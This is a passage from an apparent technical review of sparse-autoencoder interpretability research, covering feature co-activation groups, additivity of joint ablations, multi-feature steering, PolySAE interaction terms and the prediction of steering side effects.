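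The two findings are compatible because the R² of 0.87 mostly reflects matched features in separate dictionaries, while effective interference concerns pairs that compete or cooperate within a single dictionary. Researchers have good reason to use cosine similarity to identify the same feature in another SAE, but the R² doesn't support using it to guess which features of one SAE will be active together.

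### Finding causal groups by co-activation

Some researchers skip decoder directions and begin with co-activation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of features that represent a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". They used Gemma 2 2B with public SAEs of 16,384 features at each layer, and built the groups as follows:

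- for each token in a prompt, take the five most active features at every layer
- connect two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9
- remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text
- treat each connected cluster that remains as a group.

They then removed each group and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For most prompts, only a few groups had a large effect, so co-activation alone poorly predicted which groups mattered. The researchers chose influential groups to represent each concept and relation, partly by hand.

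To test the chosen groups, they removed the group for something in the prompt and strengthened the group for something else. When a prompt asked for the capital of China, for example, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group should produce "Abuja". The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended answer:

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
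| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformation of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Groups worked better than single features. On the country task, using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation gave 83%, 83% and 75%. The country groups were fairly specific. Removing them left accuracy at about 100% on other country questions and on the verb task, and at 93% on translation. Removing the verb groups, however, lowered accuracy on every task to between 63% and 73%.

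These results are good evidence that the chosen groups affect the model's answers, but weaker evidence that the features within a group influence one another. The country prompts have only about 30 tokens, and two features that are active on "China" and nowhere else in the prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, whether or not they influence each other. The researchers also chose the steering strength that worked best on each task, and doubling it for countries reduced success from 96% to 54%.

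The success rates for changing both the concept and the relation don't establish a joint effect. If the two changes succeeded independently, the expected rate on the country task would be 0.96 × 0.93, or 89%, almost the same as the observed 90%. The observed rate is below the expected 74% on the translation task and above the expected 11% on the verb task. Success rates are in any case too coarse to show whether the two effects on the model's scores are additive.

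Deng and colleagues don't compare their groups with ones built from decoder cosine, and the two methods might select many of the same features. The China group runs through nearly all the layers. If the residual stream carries one direction across those layers, neighbouring features in the group would have high cosines, and the matching method of Laptev and colleagues would find them too. The relation groups lie mostly in later layers. Researchers could compute the cosine for each connection from the published SAEs, and steering with cosine-based groups of the same size would show which method finds the more useful features.

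Another result hints that persistence matters. When Deng and colleagues applied their method to transcoders on the translation task, they succeeded in changing the language only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for SAEs. Transcoders cover only what each MLP adds, so a direction that merely persists needn't appear again at each layer. However, Deng and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to information that the transcoders fail to capture. They also used a lower correlation threshold and skipped the step that removes common features, so the comparison is inconclusive.

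## Experiments that remove or steer several features together

Deng and colleagues recorded only whether the model gave the intended answer, which is too coarse to measure joint effects. Ma and colleagues measured the strength of the response for many combinations of features from one layer.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose the prompt is "She paid the cheque into her bank", and the behaviour of interest is the gap between the model's scores for "account" and "side" as the next word. Researchers run the prompt four times with different features removed (the numbers are invented):

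| Features kept | Gap between the scores | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.75 |
| *bank* only | 1 | 1.75 |
| *money* only | 2 | 2.75 |
| Both | 6 | 5.25 |

The four-run formula gives a joint effect of 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3. Each feature's effect changes by this amount depending on whether the other is present. The *bank* feature adds 4 to the gap when *money* is present but only 1 when it is absent. Ablating only *bank* measures the effect of 4 but doesn't show that three quarters of it depends on *money*. Ablating *bank* and *money* separately lowers the gap by 4 and 5, which add up to 9, but ablating both together lowers it by only 6.

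Ablating one feature at a time has no effect when either feature is enough by itself. For example, if the gap is 6 with either feature or both, and 0 with neither, then ablating one feature leaves the gap at 6, while ablating both changes it by −6.

The additive predictions in the table add a fixed value for each feature, 2.5 for *bank* and 3.5 for *money*, to a constant of −0.75. These three numbers give the best fit to the four runs, but every prediction is still off by 0.75. The mean squared error is about 0.56 and the variance of the four gaps is about 5.19, so the additive model leaves 11% of the variance unexplained. Ma and colleagues call this share the SAE additivity residual, or SAR₁. The residual is therefore only 0.11 even though the joint effect is half as large as the full gap of 6.

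### Sixteen features at a time

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues chose the 16 features with the largest activations at one layer and token. They subtracted the contributions of some of these features and kept the rest of the vector, including the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They ran the remaining layers and recorded the behaviour. Sixteen features can be kept or removed in 65,536 combinations, so they sampled 384 at random, keeping each feature with probability one half. They fitted a model to 256 of these combinations and tested it on the other 128.

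For each pair, the pairwise term uses the joint effect averaged over random sets of the other features. If SAR₂ is the share of variance that remains unexplained when the model has a term for every pair as well as every feature, then

SAR₁ − SAR₂ = Σ (average joint effect of i and k)² / (16 V)

where the sum runs over all pairs and V is the variance of the behaviour. In the example, the only pair contributes 3² / (16 × 5.19), or 0.11, which is the whole residual. With 16 features there are 120 pairs. Effects that need three or more features stay in SAR₂.

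The main experiments covered Gemma 3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six tasks, such as copying a name, choosing the right verb form and recalling a fact. Most tasks measured behaviour as the difference between the model's scores for a right and a wrong answer. The median residual was positive in all 57 settings, which included tests at other layers and on smaller models. A control that replaced the later layers with a linear function gave residuals of practically zero, as the algebra requires.

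The size of the residuals is more informative than their sign. At the main layer studied in each large model, the median residuals ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so an additive model explained about 92% to 98% of the variance. Residuals were often much larger in early layers. For name copying in GPT-2 small, the median residual was 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.013 at layer 10.

The lowest residual in the copying tests, 0.0007, came from the last of Pythia-70M's six layers. Cosine similarity should predict joint effects best at the end of a model, but this result suggests there may be very little joint effect to predict there.

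### What pairwise terms add

Researchers often want to know which combination of features has the largest effect, which only requires ranking the combinations correctly. Ma and colleagues measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour across the test combinations. The additive model alone averaged 0.9782 across the 18 main settings. Adding pairwise terms improved rank fidelity in every setting and raised the average to 0.9959.

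The pairwise model might do better than the additive model only because it is more flexible, with 137 adjustable numbers instead of 17. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairwise terms with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms. The pairwise model did better than this alternative in all 18 settings, which is good evidence that pairs in particular matter.

Pairwise terms usually accounted for between 60% and 90% of what the additive model left unexplained. The true percentage is probably higher, because 256 runs are few for fitting 137 coefficients. With pairwise terms included, the unexplained share averaged 0.031 with 160 runs and 0.009 with 256. The usual formula for overfitting in linear regression reproduces this decline almost exactly, and it implies that the unexplained share would fall to about 0.004 with unlimited runs.

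The additive model's high rank fidelity doesn't mean that 16 single ablations would predict combinations equally well. The fitted value for a feature averages its effect over many backgrounds, while a single ablation measures the effect only when every other feature is present. In the worked example, single ablations predict a gap of 6 − 9 = −3 when both features are removed. The fitted model predicts −0.75, much closer to the true value of 0.

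Joint effects also shrank with milder interventions. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each feature's contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings. The second-derivative formula predicts this, because halving two contributions halves their separate effects but divides their joint effect by four.

### Strong pairs behind a small residual

Important interactions are still possible when the residual is 0.02. SAR₁ adds up squared effects and compares the total with the variance from all the features together, so it gives little information about the largest pair.

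Suppose 16 features have equal separate effects, SAR₁ is 0.02, and the whole residual comes from pairs. Each feature then has an average effect of about 0.50 standard deviations of the behaviour. If all 120 pairs interact equally, each has an average joint effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, a tenth of a single feature's effect. If only one pair interacts, the residual is the same, but that pair's joint effect is about 0.57 standard deviations, which is larger than any single feature's effect.

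Two features can also interact more strongly than their average joint effect suggests. If *bank* and *money* reinforce each other when a third feature is present and weaken each other when it is absent, the two cases may cancel in the pairwise term, and the interaction then counts as a three-feature effect. A median residual can also hide unusual prompts. For pronouns in Llama 3.1 8B, the median was 0.082, but one example prompt had a residual of 0.168.

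Finding a model's AND-like combinations therefore requires the individual pairwise terms, not just SAR₁. Most of the 120 terms for a prompt could be close to zero while a few are large. A predictor that uses little compute would have to identify those few interactions.

### Rotated directions

Ma and colleagues also tested whether additivity depends on the directions the SAE learned. They used random rotations to replace the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them. The mixtures lie in the same subspace and have the same sum, so keeping or removing all of them gives the same activations as with the original contributions. The activations differ only when some of the mixtures are removed and others are kept.

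The original SAE contributions had a lower median residual than the rotated contributions in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.0218 for the original contributions and 0.1196 for the rotated ones. Other differences were very small, such as 0.0646 versus 0.0656 for greater-than comparisons in the same model.

This comparison is indirect evidence about decoder cosine. If the 16 contributions were perpendicular and equally long, they would remain so after any rotation. The original and rotated sets would then have identical cosines, and the difference in additivity would have to come from how each set aligns with what later layers read. Real contributions differ in length and aren't exactly perpendicular, so the argument is only suggestive.

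Another possible explanation for the result is that SAE features look more additive partly because their contributions are so unequal in length. Suppose one of the 16 features supplies nearly all the effect. The behaviour then takes only two values, depending on whether that feature is present, and an additive model can fit two values perfectly however nonlinear the later layers are. A rotation spreads the large contribution over many mixtures, so the behaviour takes many values and any curvature becomes visible. Comparing SAE features with rotated contributions of similarly unequal lengths would help separate the two explanations.

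Ma and colleagues don't compare their pairwise terms with decoder cosines, so their study shows how large joint effects are but not whether the angle between two features predicts them. The comparison would take little extra computation, since every prompt already has 120 fitted terms and the decoder directions are available. But it should account for activations, and it would need more runs per prompt because errors in the individual terms would weaken any correlation.

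### Steering with several features

Additive predictions did much worse when Ma and colleagues steered with several features. They took 16 features that other researchers had published for steering Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They added the features' directions in 1,024 combinations and recorded the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions. An additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Including pairwise terms reduced this to 39% and raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

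Pairwise terms improved rank fidelity in 10 of 14 subjects, with the largest gain in chemistry, from 0.32 to 0.71. But in law, rank fidelity fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Each subject had only 100 questions, so one changed answer moved accuracy by a percentage point, and the pairwise model may have fitted some of this noise.

The steering residual isn't directly comparable with the residuals for removing features. The 16 steering features are in 16 different layers, so adding one can change how the model processes the text before the next is added. The results therefore mix this downstream influence with the kind of joint effects that two features in the same layer can have. In addition, accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes another, which can make the response less additive even if the underlying scores change smoothly.

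Steering experiments also need to test each feature alone at the same strength used in the pair. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a small test that suppressed three features in pairs, with each feature at a strength of −500. Every pair made the model's explanation of an engine break down, but so did each feature alone at −1,000. Two features at −500 may simply add up to an equally large disturbance, so measuring their joint effect would require single-feature runs at −500.

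### Interaction terms in the decoder

An SAE can also have interactions built into its decoder. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary encoder but adds decoder terms for pairs and triples of features. An ordinary SAE can represent "Starbucks", the paper's motivating example, with a single dedicated feature or by adding the directions of separate *star* and *coffee* features. That sum can't distinguish the company from a text that mentions stars and coffee. A PolySAE can add another vector when both features are active.

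Leaving out the terms for triples, the reconstruction is

ĥ = b_dec + Σ z_i d_i + λ₂ Σ z_i z_k C(u_i ∗ u_k)

Each feature i has a short list of numbers, u_i. The interaction strength of features i and k is the length of λ₂ C(u_i ∗ u_k), where ∗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and the matrix C turns the result into a vector in the residual stream. This strength therefore depends only on the trained weights. In GPT-2 small, each list has 64 entries, so about 134 million pairs can share a modest number of parameters.

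A small example shows that decoder cosine doesn't determine this strength. Suppose the lists have two entries, the angle between two features' decoder directions equals the angle between their lists, and C preserves lengths. The lists (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and their product is (1, −1). Two features that both have the list (1, 1) have a cosine of 1, and their product, (1, 1), has the same length as (1, −1). The lists (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) are also perpendicular, but their product is zero. A pair with a cosine of 0 can therefore have the same strength as a pair with a cosine of 1, or a strength of zero. In the PolySAE for GPT-2 small, each feature's decoder direction depends on 768 numbers, and the pairwise terms use only the first 64. The paper doesn't report how strength relates to decoder cosine in trained models.

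Koromilas and colleagues compare the strength of the interaction between two features with how often both are active together. Over a million web texts, the correlation was 0.06. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance of activations had a correlation of 0.82 with the same counts. They conclude that the PolySAE has learned how meanings combine, largely independently of frequency.

The low correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion, because arbitrary weights would also have a correlation near zero with co-activation. Covariance is computed from the activations, so it is bound to follow co-activation to some extent. The shared lists also create a problem for what the paper calls latent interactions, which are strong interactions between features that rarely occur together. Training adjusts u_i and u_k on every token where either feature is active with any other feature, so two features could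 end up with a strong interaction even though they were rarely active together during training.

The examples are more persuasive. They include *surgery* and *transgender* for gender reassignment surgery, *genetic* and *mod* for "genetically-modified", and *Canada* and *oil* for the Keystone pipeline. They come from the strongest fifth of pairs, but the paper gives no co-activation counts for them, so it is unclear which pairs rarely activate together. Koromilas and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to rate how well 70,000 pairs with non-negligible strength matched a combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. Ratings for weak pairs would show whether that share is unusual, since a text that activates both features may often seem to combine them.

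All these interactions concern reconstruction. If the vector for "Starbucks" differs from the sum of the *star* and *coffee* directions, the difference reflects what earlier layers have written, not its effect on later layers. A pair can have a large PolySAE term without a joint effect on the next word, or the reverse. The term also differs from effective interference, which comes from the angle between two ordinary contributions.

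The extra terms didn't consistently improve reconstruction either. Error was lower than with an ordinary SAE in 3 of 12 settings, higher in 7 and the same after rounding in 2. A PolySAE can always match an ordinary SAE by setting its extra terms to zero, so they seem to add little to reconstruction. The features did become more useful for classifying texts, with an average gain of about 8 percentage points in F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

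Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts by adding pairs of decoder directions (d_i + d_k), without the vector for their interaction. PolySAE directions raised the rank of the intended word in 71% of 324 tests and did better than standard SAE directions for 21 of the concepts. This suggests that a PolySAE learns better directions for individual features for use in steering, but the experiment didn't test whether the learned interactions affect the model.

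### Predicting the side effects of steering

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) used decoder cosine as one of its predictors of how cleanly a feature would steer. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, one feature at a time, so the experiment measures downstream influence, not joint effects. For each feature, Duan added the decoder vector to the residual stream and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently the model's output scores changed in the same direction across texts. Collateral spread is how many features in a later SAE changed by more than 0.05.

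The predictors fall into four groups:

- decoder geometry, which includes the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and crowding
- activation statistics, such as how often a feature is active
- co-activation with other features
- the direct effect of the decoder vector on the output scores, ignoring the layers in between.

Crowding is the average absolute cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours in the same SAE. It gives one number per feature, so it might predict how many later features will change but not which ones.

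Duan fitted a linear model to some features and tested it on others. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values. The combined predictors leave out activation strength:

| Model | Stability, geometry only | Stability, combined | Spread, geometry only | Spread, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
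| Gemma 2 2B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

In GPT-2 small, geometry alone predicted collateral spread almost as well as the full set of predictors. Crowding was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.47. This is probably because a direction added to the residual stream passes directly to the later SAE. If a feature has many close neighbours and the later SAE has near copies of them, adding the feature's direction increases the activations of all those copies at once.

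Geometry barely predicted collateral spread in Pythia-70M, although the same reasoning should apply to that model, where Duan measured the effects only one layer later. The best single predictor of spread was the size of the direct effect on the output scores. Crowding helped predict stability, with more crowded features steering less consistently.

The high score for Llama 3.1 8B is weaker evidence about angles than it seems, because its decoder vectors differ in length and Duan added each one at full length. Length alone correlated at 0.73 with the size of the effect on the output scores. When Duan divided collateral spread by that effect size, the correlation for geometry fell from 0.54 to 0.27. The other three SAEs have decoder vectors of equal length, so they don't have this problem.

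Duan then used the predictions to choose which features to steer on new texts. In GPT-2 small, features predicted to be clean from their geometry had a stability of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for those predicted to be messy. They also had about 13% less collateral spread per unit of effect, but this difference wasn't significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. With the combined predictors, selection improved only stability in Pythia-70M and only collateral spread in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the improvement in Gemma was small.

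The results depend on the dictionary as well as the model. Duan repeated the Llama experiment with SAEs of about 128,000 features instead of 32,000, keeping the layers, texts and steering method the same. The combined predictors still did much better than a feature's frequency or activation strength, but geometry no longer helped to choose clean features. In the smaller dictionary, the features classed as clean by geometry had about 17% less collateral spread per unit of effect than those classed as messy. In the larger one, they had about 6% more, a difference small enough to be due to chance.
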